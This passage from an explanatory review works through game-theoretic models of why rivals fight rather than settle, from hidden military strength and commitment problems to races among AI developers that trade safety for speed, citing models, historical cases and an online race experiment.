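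The stall can be long even if the government makes offers as fast as it likes. Its maximum length depends on a ratio, A, which is what the two sides would save by settling if the rebels are weak, divided by the difference between strong and weak rebels' minimum demands. In the revenue example, weak rebels demand at least 0.3 and the government expects 0.6 from fighting them, so settling saves 0.1. The minimum demands differ by 0.3, so A is one third. If A were 1 or more, the government would have no offers to regret, and the war's length would approach zero as offers became more frequent.

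When A is below 1 and weak and strong rebels are equally likely to survive each period of fighting, the war can last at most 2 ln(1/A) / (ρ + λ) years, where ρ is the yearly discount rate and λ is the yearly rate at which one side wins outright. If a fight to the finish would take four years on average, λ is 0.25, and with a discount rate of 5% the war can last up to 7.3 years. This limit applies to any government that initially thinks the chance that the rebels are weak is above one in three.

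The formula assumes that the government learns nothing from the rebels' survival. Often it would learn something, because weak rebels are more likely to collapse. Fearon and Jin find that wars are then more likely to start, but that their maximum length is at most half of what it would otherwise be. So battles do help the government learn, though not necessarily very fast. In one of their examples of an insurgency, the government can never defeat strong rebels and would need three years on average to defeat weak ones, and fighting wastes a tenth of the revenue. The average war lasts 3.4 years with monthly offers and 3.0 with weekly ones, and the longest lasts more than eight years in both cases.

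One objection to such models is that they let only the uninformed side make offers. Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) analysed a model with counteroffers, in which states that are patient enough can reach a peaceful agreement despite private information. They concluded that private information leads to war only when combined with another factor, such as leaders' need for quick results at home, obstacles to rapid counteroffers, or tactics that lock the rivals into fighting. Fearon and Jin expect some delay to remain if the informed side makes the offers, but they did not solve that version.

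### Fighting because acceptance reveals weakness

The government in these examples keeps to any deal the rebels accept, even one it regrets, but no court can make a real government do so. In *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, Fearon (2007) considers a government that can worsen its terms once it learns that the rebels are weak. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it can stop the government from learning anything from offers.

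Suppose that during the war the government gets 0.3 of the yearly revenue, the rebels get 0.2, and the rest is wasted. The government can never defeat strong rebels, who will settle for 0.2 a year. It would need three years on average to defeat weak ones, and it discounts the future at 5% a year. For weak rebels, fighting until they are defeated is worth the same as a permanent yearly share of less than 0.03, so the government could push them down to that share if it knew they were weak. Accepting an offer of 0.1 would reveal their weakness, and the government would soon cut their share to that level. The government could try to compensate them with a large first payment, but strong rebels would also take the money and then go back to war.

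The government can now find out whether the rebels are weak only by fighting. It may still announce terms, but both sides know that the rebels will refuse them. As the rebels survive, the government becomes less sure that they are weak, and eventually it offers 0.2, which both kinds of rebels accept. With these numbers, Fearon's formula implies that the government makes this offer once its estimate of the chance that they are weak has fallen to 37.5%. At that point, another year of war would cost it half the revenue, which equals its expected gain from the chance of victory.

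A government that starts out 80% sure that the rebels are weak reaches this point after 5.7 years of fighting without victory. The average war lasts 3.2 years, because the government often wins first. Weak rebels have only a 15% chance of lasting long enough to get the good offer, but they prefer that chance to a share of 0.03.

In this model, even slight doubt about the rebels' strength can cause a long war. If the government were certain that the rebels were weak, it would offer them their 0.03 and there would be no war. If it were only 99% certain, weak rebels would fight in the hope of passing for strong ones, and the war would last about three years on average and could last fifteen. The rebels are afraid to accept a deal because accepting would change what the government knows about them. It would not change their strength, which is fixed in the model, so the war is not caused by the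 prospect of one side becoming stronger later.

Fearon's result depends on how much the government can take back from weak rebels once they reveal themselves. If they could keep a large enough share, the government could again use offers to tell them from strong rebels. Fearon and Jin examined the case in which weak rebels keep the most generous terms the government would prefer to war. A sufficiently confident government then begins with serious offers, but stops making them and fights once it would have to offer terms it would regret. Here, an outside power that could enforce the first deal would do more good than one that gave both sides a better military assessment.

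Fearon and Jin think this explanation fits many wars better than Blainey's does. If battles gradually corrected optimism, the two sides should keep adjusting their demands, but their war aims often change little for years before they suddenly negotiate. The lengths of wars give the argument mixed support. Since the Second World War, the median civil war has lasted eight years, but the median war between states has lasted 3.4 months, so wars between states don't usually involve a long stall.

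Battles may also change the strength they are supposed to measure. In a model by Krainin, Thomas and Wiseman (2020), rebels grow weaker as they fight, and long wars can occur in which fighting alternates with settlement offers. Reducing the government's uncertainty may even make war more likely in the model.

### Aims that battles do not measure

A state may know how strong its rival is but not how much that rival wants. In *Slow to Learn*, Spaniel and Bils (2018) examine uncertainty about how far one side wishes to conquer the other. If the uninformed side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, this uncertainty works the same way as uncertainty about who would win. But if the two sides bargain while they fight, the uninformed side never fully distinguishes the different kinds of rival, and Slantchev's principle that fighting brings beliefs together fails.

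Battles are poor evidence of a rival's aims. If a rival's army would win 60% of its battles whether the rival wanted one province or the whole country, a victory is equally likely under either aim, so by Bayes' rule no number of battles changes the odds between them. The offers a rival accepts or refuses may reveal more, but a state with modest aims has some reason to refuse offers as an ambitious state would, in order to get better terms.

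This matters for the hopeful view because its calculations are about who would win. Two sides can come to agree on that and still disagree about what a settlement must include to last.

### Waiting to be proved right

Even fast learning can delay a deal. In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), the economist Muhamet Yildiz studied optimistic bargainers who know that they disagree and expect events to show who is right. He found that they reach a deal on a date they could have predicted at the start, and never earlier. Each holds out because it expects the evidence to make the other more reasonable.

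For example, two companies are negotiating over how to divide a market worth 1, and neither can take it by force. In a year, an independent test will show whose product is better. Both expect the winner to get 0.8 of the market and the loser 0.2. Each is 75% sure that it will win, so each expects a share of 0.65. Waiting wastes a tenth of the market, which reduces this to 0.585. Together they demand 1.17 to settle today, which is more than the whole market, so they wait.

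Now suppose nobody has planned a test. Each company is as confident as before, but it knows its rival will be equally confident next year. Waiting would waste a tenth of the market and persuade nobody, so they may as well divide the market evenly now. Yildiz had earlier proved more generally that rivals agree immediately if they will remain optimistic enough for long enough. Optimism delays a deal only if the rivals expect it to be corrected.

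Whether a test causes delay depends on when it takes place and how much it will reveal. With the same losses each year, the companies still wait for a test two years away, because each values waiting at 0.53 of the market. If the test is three years away, that value falls to 0.47 and they settle at once. They also settle at once if the test is a year away but will only move the terms to 0.6 and 0.4, because each then values waiting at just under half the market. The tests most likely to delay an agreement are therefore those that will soon provide clear evidence. Announcing such a test to help rivals agree may delay their agreement until after it takes place.

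When evidence arrives gradually, the rivals can settle before they have seen all of it. Early results change their minds most, and *Bargaining with Optimism*, Yildiz's 2011 review of this research, explains that they settle once they are learning too slowly to justify waiting longer. The more patient they are, the longer they wait. Elections can also delay political agreements. In Simsek and Yildiz's *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, the two sides know how much bargaining power each has today, but each can hope that the vote will give it more.

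This kind of waiting is hard to explain if rivals share a common prior. Fey and Ramsay's reasoning implies that a rational company would ask why its rival is also looking forward to the test, and would become less confident of the result. The argument therefore applies to rivals who are biased, or who started with different beliefs and do not treat each other's confidence as evidence.

The companies could also avoid the delay by agreeing today that whichever one the test favours will get 0.8 of the market. Each would then expect 0.65 without wasting a year, so both would sign. But the company that does worse must then give up most of the market, so the agreement is worth signing only if it will be enforced.

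## The view that knowing who is ahead can make a race more dangerous

Kreps's case for clarity rests on the assumption that rivals behave more safely once they can see who is ahead. In a race to build a dangerous technology, whether they do depends on the gap they see. Competitors choose how careful to be, and precautions take time and money that could have gone into winning. A competitor that discovers it is far ahead can take precautions with little risk of losing its lead, and one that discovers it is hopelessly behind gains little by skipping them. But two competitors that discover they are level may both cut back on safety to get in front.

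### Three levels of knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone.

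A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − η, and a disaster at 0, where η is the enmity between the teams. When η is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when η is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compared races in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, races in which each team knows only its own, and races in which every team knows everyone's. In each case they looked for safety levels that no team would want to change, given what the others were doing.

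When everything is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead. Suppose one of two teams is ahead by Δ in capability and chooses safety s. To overtake, the laggard must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then also its chance of a successful project and its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − η)s, where η is the enmity between the teams. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/η, so this is the most safety the leader can choose without tempting the laggard to overtake. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.8 leaves a 20% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70% chance. Two teams that are exactly level take no precautions.

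A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(1 + η). Strong teams are careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams take risks. Teams that know nothing all choose μ/(2η). Both levels are capped at 1. These choices give the following chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities two teams might have.

| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
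|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Ignorance is always safest, and public knowledge is usually the most dangerous, a pattern that Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information." They explain that a team with private knowledge takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Doubling μ makes it about a quarter as likely that both teams are weak. With public knowledge, the leader takes large risks whenever the laggard is close, and doubling μ only halves the chance that the laggard is close.

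The fourth row is an exception. When enmity is moderate and capability matters little compared with corner-cutting, public knowledge is safer than private. Public knowledge is more dangerous with more teams, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. When enmity is 1 and μ is 2, the chance of disaster rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five.

Teams can rarely choose to know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 knew almost nothing, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Companies that train and test powerful models every month know much more, so for them the choice is between keeping that knowledge private and making it public.

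### Decisiveness

In this model the team with the best score always wins, however small its margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allowed for luck. In their model two states race for a powerful military technology. State i has capability x<sub>i</sub> and chooses safety s<sub>i</sub>, so its performance is k<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>i</sub>. Its chance of winning follows a logistic formula:

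P(i wins) = exp(m·k<sub>i</sub>) / [exp(m·k<sub>i</sub>) + exp(m·k<sub>j</sub>)]

The decisiveness of the race, m, is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6, and 98% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

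The payoffs are the same as before. State i expects

u<sub>i</sub> = s<sub>i</sub>·P(i wins) + (1 − η)·s<sub>j</sub>·P(j wins)

The first term is the chance that competitor i wins without a disaster, and the second is what i still gets if its rival wins without one. Cutting safety raises P(i wins) but lowers the value of winning.

If both states' capabilities are public and exactly equal, each state chooses a safety level of 2/(mη), or full safety if that exceeds 1. The table gives the chance of disaster for equal capabilities and for two sizes of gap, with enmity at 0.9.

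| Decisiveness | Level | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 56% | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 89% | 54% | 4% |

At a decisiveness of 1, states gain so little from cutting corners that none of them do it. At 20, revealing the states' capabilities leads to near-certain disaster if they are level and to very little risk if they are far apart. Whether revealing capabilities is dangerous overall depends on how often each situation arises and on what the states would have done if their capabilities had stayed hidden.

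Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. In their main simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness rises above about 6. As in the earlier model, states that do not know even their own capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

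The order changes because decisiveness affects the chance of winning much more when the advantage is small. A state with an advantage of 0.1 wins 88% of the time at a decisiveness of 20 but only 62% of the time at 5. With an advantage of 0.5, it wins almost every time at 20 and still wins 92% of the time at 5. States that know they are level are competing for small advantages, so they quickly become more careful as decisiveness falls. States that don't know each other's strength face a range of possible rivals, most of them some way ahead or behind, so they become careful more slowly. A weak state may keep cutting corners against an opponent it could never catch, though it would stop if it knew how far behind it was.

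In that simulation, public knowledge adds danger above a decisiveness of 6, but the extra danger nearly disappears when the better performer always wins. In that case, with the same settings, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues put the chance of disaster at about 49.5% under both private and public knowledge. With a higher μ, the extra danger would persist.

Other features of a race affect how dangerous it is, regardless of what the states know. Greater enmity never makes either state safer. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both states cut safety further, because each now gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This version of the race is closer to AI, where several companies release powerful systems and any of them could cause an accident.

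### Missiles, satellites and the bomb

One of the four cases Emery-Xu and colleagues use to illustrate their argument is the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing them "like sausages." The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. Public knowledge of the true numbers might have prevented the rush. Another case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most states without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are, and have accepted inspections and peaceful nuclear technology under the treaty instead of racing.

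The other two cases involve small gaps. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed Americans that they were narrowly behind, and President Eisenhower, who had given the satellite programme low priority, sped it up. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without starting a race.

These cases fit the model loosely. The Americans were wrong about Soviet missile strength, and the model covers ignorance but not mistaken beliefs. Building a thousand missiles also differs from skimping on safety, the only choice states have in the model. South Africa had reasons for secrecy besides avoiding a race, since discovery could have brought isolation or retaliation.

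The atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. It spent heavily, and in 1945 it tested the bomb although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

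Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and that secrecy is safer near the end. A race may gradually reveal who is stronger, but the best evidence tends to arrive late, when by their account openness is less safe. They also expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, as much of recent AI does. In 2023 they warned against believing hype about human-level AI because experts still thought it was decades away, but progress since then has made that argument much weaker.

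### Danger without optimism

Two states that know they are level each put their chance of winning at 50%. Their estimates add up to 100%, so further rounds of the race have no mutual optimism to correct. Yet at a decisiveness of 20, their chance of disaster is 89%. Rivals' estimates can therefore converge completely while the race remains as dangerous as it could be.

The danger also gives the rivals a stronger reason to settle. With an enmity of 0.9, each of these states expects a payoff of only 0.06 from the race, but would expect 0.55 if both kept to full safety. In Fearon's terms, the danger is a cost of fighting, and higher costs widen the range of settlements both sides would accept. The rivals cannot use this wider range in either model, because they choose their safety levels separately and cannot make agreements.

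*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues by letting firms pledge, before the race ends, that the winner will give a share of its winnings to good causes. Suppose the enmity between two firms is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. Without a pledge, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and its expected payoff is 0.3 while the laggard's is zero. If they pledge half the winnings, and each values money given to these causes at 80% of money it keeps, losing becomes less bad. The leader can then raise its safety to 0.54 without tempting the laggard to overtake, and the expected payoffs rise to 0.49 for the leader and 0.22 for the laggard.

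Bova and colleagues find that firms have the most to gain from a pledge when the race is most dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. The exception is a firm with a very wide lead, which can be fully safe without a pledge and so would give its money away and get nothing in return. These findings assume that the winner keeps its pledge.

### Laggards who gamble and laggards who give up

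An uneven race can be more dangerous than a close one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that climb through three levels of knowledge at unpredictable times. Each can see the other's level, and in every period a state may deploy the technology or wait. If it deploys the most powerful version it can build, it is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster, than if it deploys a weaker version that it understands better. At the third level, it can deploy without risk.

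Here the danger comes from a laggard that hates to lose and still has some chance of winning. In a simplified example, winning is worth 0 to the laggard, disaster is worth −1, and losing is worth minus its enmity. If it waits, it will certainly lose. If it deploys now, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a 70% chance of losing. With an enmity of 0.2, waiting is worth −0.2 and deploying −0.24, so it waits. With an enmity of 0.6, waiting is worth −0.6 and deploying −0.52, so it deploys. If its chance of winning were only 2%, deploying would be worth −0.63, and it would wait even at the higher enmity.

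If such a laggard catches up, it may become more careful, because it can now win about as often with a weaker version that it understands. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating, and those far behind have given up, but a runner who is slightly behind can win only by cheating. When enmity is low or the laggard is very weak, the usual pattern holds, and a close race is riskier than an uneven one.

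The disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues comes from different assumptions about what evenly matched rivals can do. In the earlier model, each team makes a single choice and loses ground with any added safety, so evenly matched teams drive each other to cut safety. In the later model, states can wait and can win with a safer version, so they have less reason to cut it. AI developers can delay a release or restrict who may use a system, which is a reason to prefer the later model, although a company that expects its rivals to release within weeks may not feel able to wait.

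Stafford and colleagues assume that positions are always visible, so their results address which positions are dangerous, not whether to reveal them. They do point out that openness could backfire, because a state that learns its rival's secrets finds out how to catch up as well as how far behind it is. A laggard that would have given up may then become strong enough to gamble.

People who run innovation contests are familiar with the problem of competitors giving up when they fall behind. In Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir's *Designing Dynamic Contests*, two competitors must complete two stages, and nobody knows at the start whether the first stage is possible. News that one competitor has completed it discourages the other, who is now less likely to win, but also proves that the stage is possible.

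The size of the prize determines whether the laggard continues. Suppose effort costs 1 a year, the first stage takes half a year on average and the second takes two years, and both competitors discount the future at 10% a year. By Bimpikis and colleagues' formula, the leader will carry on for any prize above 2, but a laggard who knows it is behind needs a prize of at least 3.1. With a prize between these figures, announcing the leader's success ends the competition. The organiser of an ordinary contest wants to avoid this, and in their model does best by withholding news of progress for a time and then announcing it. In a dangerous race, an outsider might be glad to see the laggard quit. But powerful AI is a very large prize, so the laggard stays in, having learned from the announcement that the goal can be reached.

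### Warnings that reveal a lead

A developer can reveal its progress without meaning to. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a laboratory that discovers a dangerous capability in its own system. A public warning lets others prepare defences. But because advanced laboratories are more likely to make such discoveries, a rival that reads the warning may conclude that it is behind and speed up, though only if it could still catch up. An insurmountable lead would discourage it.

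Suppose that 60% of the laboratories that find a hazard are advanced, and that a rival speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory it faces has at least a 50% chance of being advanced. If every laboratory had to report hazards, the rival would always speed up after a warning. If reporting is voluntary, more of the advanced laboratories keep quiet, because they lose more when the rival speeds up. Suppose they lose twice as much as other laboratories do, and twice the reward for a warning. Then in equilibrium exactly half of the laboratories that warn are advanced, and the rival speeds up after a quarter of warnings. Doubling the reward doubles both the number of warnings and the share of them that cause the rival to speed up. The rival's estimate of the chance that a laboratory that warns is advanced stays at 50%, so an observer who tracked only that estimate would miss the change.

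Ding finds that voluntary warnings lower the risk of an accident, even though the race is faster, if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would harm it too. This is no longer guaranteed once outsiders pay for warnings.

### Why hidden progress can also be dangerous

Rivals that can respond to each other over time may use information to restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a slower, fixed rate. Whenever the more capable system is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. When the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. When it is high, the firms can hold development to the pace of safety research, and endless racing is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last.

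In their pacing equilibrium, a laggard races until it catches up, while the leader goes a certain distance beyond safety research and then pauses. Firms that are level and not too far beyond safety research both pause, because each would see the other start to move and could follow. Pausing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal systems for some time before release. A firm that races at full speed and hides its work for six months gains six months' progress before its rival reacts, and a longer delay makes cheating more tempting.

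This result is consistent with the earlier ones. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each competitor chooses once, so information about a close rival can only give it a reason to compete harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, competitors can also use that information to check that a close rival has paused. Publishing who is ahead is therefore most dangerous when rivals cannot respond to each other before the race is decided, and most useful when they can detect early that one of them has stopped holding back.

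### A race in which everyone sees the score

All of these results come from theory, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put paid participants in a race online. They analysed 2,888 decisions that 338 people made after the first round. Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

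The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner could then lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of their choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers did not face this risk, and a winner's setback did not hurt their opponent.

The results supported neither of the hypotheses registered before data collection. The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but 56% of choices were unsafe in both groups. Participants' general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

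The prize may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safe development tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses unsafe development just once, that player wins outright and expects about 99 points even when the maximum risk is 90%, or 103 when it is 60%. In the models' terms, this race is as decisive as possible, because a lead of half a step always wins.

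In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, 64% of choices were unsafe. This suggests that risk matters somewhat, but the groups played at different times and differed in other ways. For example, about 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

The title of the paper comes from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing that their hypotheses had failed. The clearest pattern is that people responded to their opponent's last move. The odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the opponent made an unsafe move, depending on the specification. The effect was smaller in the preregistered type of model and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

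The evidence about being behind is weaker, and the paper's title claims more than the data support. In the simplest analysis that includes position, people who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. When the analysis lets the effect of position depend on both players' previous moves, each step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter if both had just played safe. This reduction was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first move. If both had just played unsafe, the same estimates imply that being ahead raised the odds by about a fifth.

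Players' positions also depended on their own choices, since a player could fall behind only by choosing safe development more often than the opponent. Those behind therefore already differed from those ahead before their positions could influence them. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their estimates do not isolate cause and effect.

Both players could always see the score, each other's moves and each other's accumulated risk. The experiment can therefore show how people behave when they know who is ahead, and it gives some support to the idea that visible corner-cutting spreads from one competitor to the other. It cannot show whether seeing the score made players more or less careful, because nobody played without it. To test that, researchers would have to hide the score from randomly chosen pairs, give some players a head start, and vary how reliably a small lead wins. The theory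 predicts that showing the score would lead level players to take more risks when small leads are decisive, and players who are far apart to take fewer.

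## The view that distrust, not misjudged strength, blocks a deal

Two rivals can agree exactly on their relative strength, know that fighting will waste part of the prize, and still fight if they expect the balance between them to change. The side that grows stronger could demand more later, and no court will hold it to a deal made today. Fearon called this a commitment problem. On this view, battles or test results could correct every false belief about strength without bringing the rivals closer to a deal.

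### A war in which nobody is mistaken

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each of three periods. Either can start a war in any period. A war reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1, and the winner takes the whole prize in that period and all later ones. B would have a 50% chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 10% chance from the second period on, perhaps because A's economy is growing faster. Both sides know all of this.

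Fighting now is worth 1.4 to each side, which is half of 3, minus 0.1. If B waits, A can give it at most the whole first-period prize, which is worth 1. A war over the remaining two periods would be worth only 0.1 to B. If A dictates the later terms, it will offer B no more than that, so waiting is worth at most 1.1. Even if B could dictate them, it would have to leave A the 1.7 that A could expect from fighting, and would keep 0.3. Waiting would then be worth at most 1.3, which is less than 1.4, so B fights at once.

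Both sides would prefer some deals to this war. For example, B could take the whole prize now and a quarter of it in each of the other two periods, which would give each side 1.5 in all. But once A was stronger, it would get 1.5 from keeping the deal and 1.7 from fighting. A would therefore break its promise, and B knows this in advance. B fears the terms it would have to accept later, not an attack by A.

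Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a general test for such cases. The rivals fight if the rising side's expected gain from fighting increases from one period to the next by more than peace would save. Here A's expected gain rises from 1.4 to 1.7, an increase of 0.3, while peace would save only the 0.2 that the two sides together would lose in a war.

The shift has to be fast as well as large. If B's chance fell to 30% in the second period and reached 10% only in the third, B could count on at least 0.5 from the last two periods. A could then avoid war by giving B nine tenths of the first prize. B still ends up just as weak, but the two sides can renegotiate halfway through the decline.

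### First strikes, mountain passes and coin tosses

Fearon identified two other kinds of commitment problem, and Powell showed that both work in the same way. One arises when attacking first gives an advantage. Suppose two evenly matched states dispute a prize worth 1, each would lose 0.1 in a war, and whichever strikes first wins 65% of the time. Each expects 0.55 from attacking, and no division can give both that much. Their chances add up to 130%, as they might under mutual optimism, but neither state is wrong, because each state's chance is calculated as if it strikes first. A state that bargains instead gives its rival the chance to attack, which amounts to a sudden shift of strength.

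The other kind arises when rivals bargain over something that would itself make one of them stronger, such as the Golan Heights. Fearon found in a 1996 model that such bargaining does not cause war if each small concession shifts strength only slightly, because the weaker side keeps giving way. A concession that shifts strength abruptly, such as a mountain pass, can cause war. But Powell calculated that if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, holding the pass would have to raise the chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points for war to result, and he thought jumps that large less plausible.

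Powell also argued that an indivisible prize is really a commitment problem. Two evenly matched rivals could toss a coin for it, which would be worth 0.5 to each, compared with 0.4 for a war. But the loser of the toss could still start a war. If only one side can hold a decisive lead in AI, rivals could in principle agree on who gets it, but the other side would have to refrain from interfering while its rival took the lead.

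Peace can also fail because it is too expensive. If two evenly matched states each get half the prize but must spend 0.2 a period on deterring the other, three periods of peace are worth 0.9 to each. A war now is worth 1.4, since the winner will no longer need to arm. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship. Both sides could save the money by disarming, but each would need to know that the other had done so.

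### How fighting can end such a war

*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) points out that if distrust causes a war, the war should end only when something removes the distrust. But it is not obvious how fighting makes a promise more believable. Destroying one side would solve the problem, but 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total victory.

They answer that fighting destroys the resources that make a surprise attack tempting. In their model, each battle uses up some of both sides' resources and may cause one side to collapse, leaving the other to take whatever remains. A side that attacks while its rival is holding back cannot collapse in that battle, so both sides are tempted to break any truce.

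An earlier version, *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2006), works through an example. Each side starts with 30 and they dispute a prize of 12, so 72 is at stake. Each side loses 1 in every battle, and each battle has an 18% chance of making one of them collapse. An even split at the start would give each side 36, but a surprise attack is worth 37.3, so no truce can hold. After twelve battles, 48 is left. An even split now gives each side 24 and a surprise attack is worth slightly less, so they make peace.

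The two sides could not have made peace one battle earlier. An even split would have given each side 25, but a surprise attack was worth 28.3 because both sides knew they would settle after one more battle. A side has less to fear from breaking a truce when peace is closer. When the two sides settle, each has 24, less than the 30 it would have kept by giving up the prize at the start.

With an 18% chance of collapse in every battle, only about 9% of wars like the one in the example would last until the settlement, and the rest would end with one side beaten. The example therefore fits badly with a record in which nearly two thirds of wars ended short of total victory. The model also covers the temptation to strike first. In the three-period example, fighting would not make A's later promises more credible unless it damaged whatever was making A stronger.

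This kind of peace is even less likely in an AI race. Racing adds to the rivals' capabilities instead of using them up, so under the model, the temptation to break a truce would grow.

### When learning prolongs a war

The standard models of hidden strength imply that a fully informed state would always concede whatever it took to avoid a war. Powell thought this gives a bizarre reading of the 1930s. Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions, hoping to satisfy him. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, the British became increasingly confident that they were dealing with someone they would rather fight than satisfy. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." What Britain learned about Hitler made war more likely.

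*Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba, 2011) combines hidden information and shifting power in one model. In this model, resolving uncertainty by fighting can prolong a war instead of ending it, and a settlement can become less likely the longer the war lasts. A side can also expand its aims during the war as it becomes more confident that its opponent will be unacceptably strong in the future.

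A change to the three-period example shows how this can happen. Suppose neither side knows whether A will grow stronger. If it does, B's chance of winning will fall to 10% as before, and if it doesn't, B's chance will stay at 50%. While both put the chance of growth at 50%, B can expect up to 1.5 from waiting even if A dictates the later terms, so they can settle. If new evidence raises the chance of growth to 90%, waiting is worth at most 1.18 to B, or 1.38 if B dictates the later terms. Both are below the 1.4 that B expects from fighting now, so B fights.

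In Slantchev's model, rivals can settle once they have nothing more to learn. Here they could have settled while still uncertain, but the evidence prevented it. Which effect is stronger in a real war depends on what the rivals are learning about. Evidence about present strength tends to help them settle, while evidence that one side is about to pull ahead can make a settlement less likely.

### Promises by the side that will be ahead

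*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives more weight to commitment problems than to private information in a race for superintelligence. Power could shift very quickly in such a race. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that a small lead might compound into a much larger one. The danger depends on how quickly the rivals can revise an agreement. In the three-period example, B accepted a decline from 50% to 10% when the two sides could renegotiate halfway. If a treaty took years to amend, even fairly steady progress would amount to a single large shift in power.

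Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Penalties for breaking such a promise, such as a loss of reputation, may look heavy today but matter little to the country once it is overwhelmingly powerful. Its intentions can also change, because new leaders take office and existing ones may want more once they can have it. A government therefore cannot fully reassure its rivals by proving that it is honest now.

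It could instead try to give up the ability to do harm. In the Perry World House and RAND volume, Karl Mueller mentions the possibility of deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure open to attack so that rivals could punish any abuse. He adds that this would be hard to arrange because many private companies own the infrastructure and much of it is redundant. Patell and Guest think that if the United States were certain to gain such power alone, a credible promise might require technical breakthroughs as well as much policy effort.

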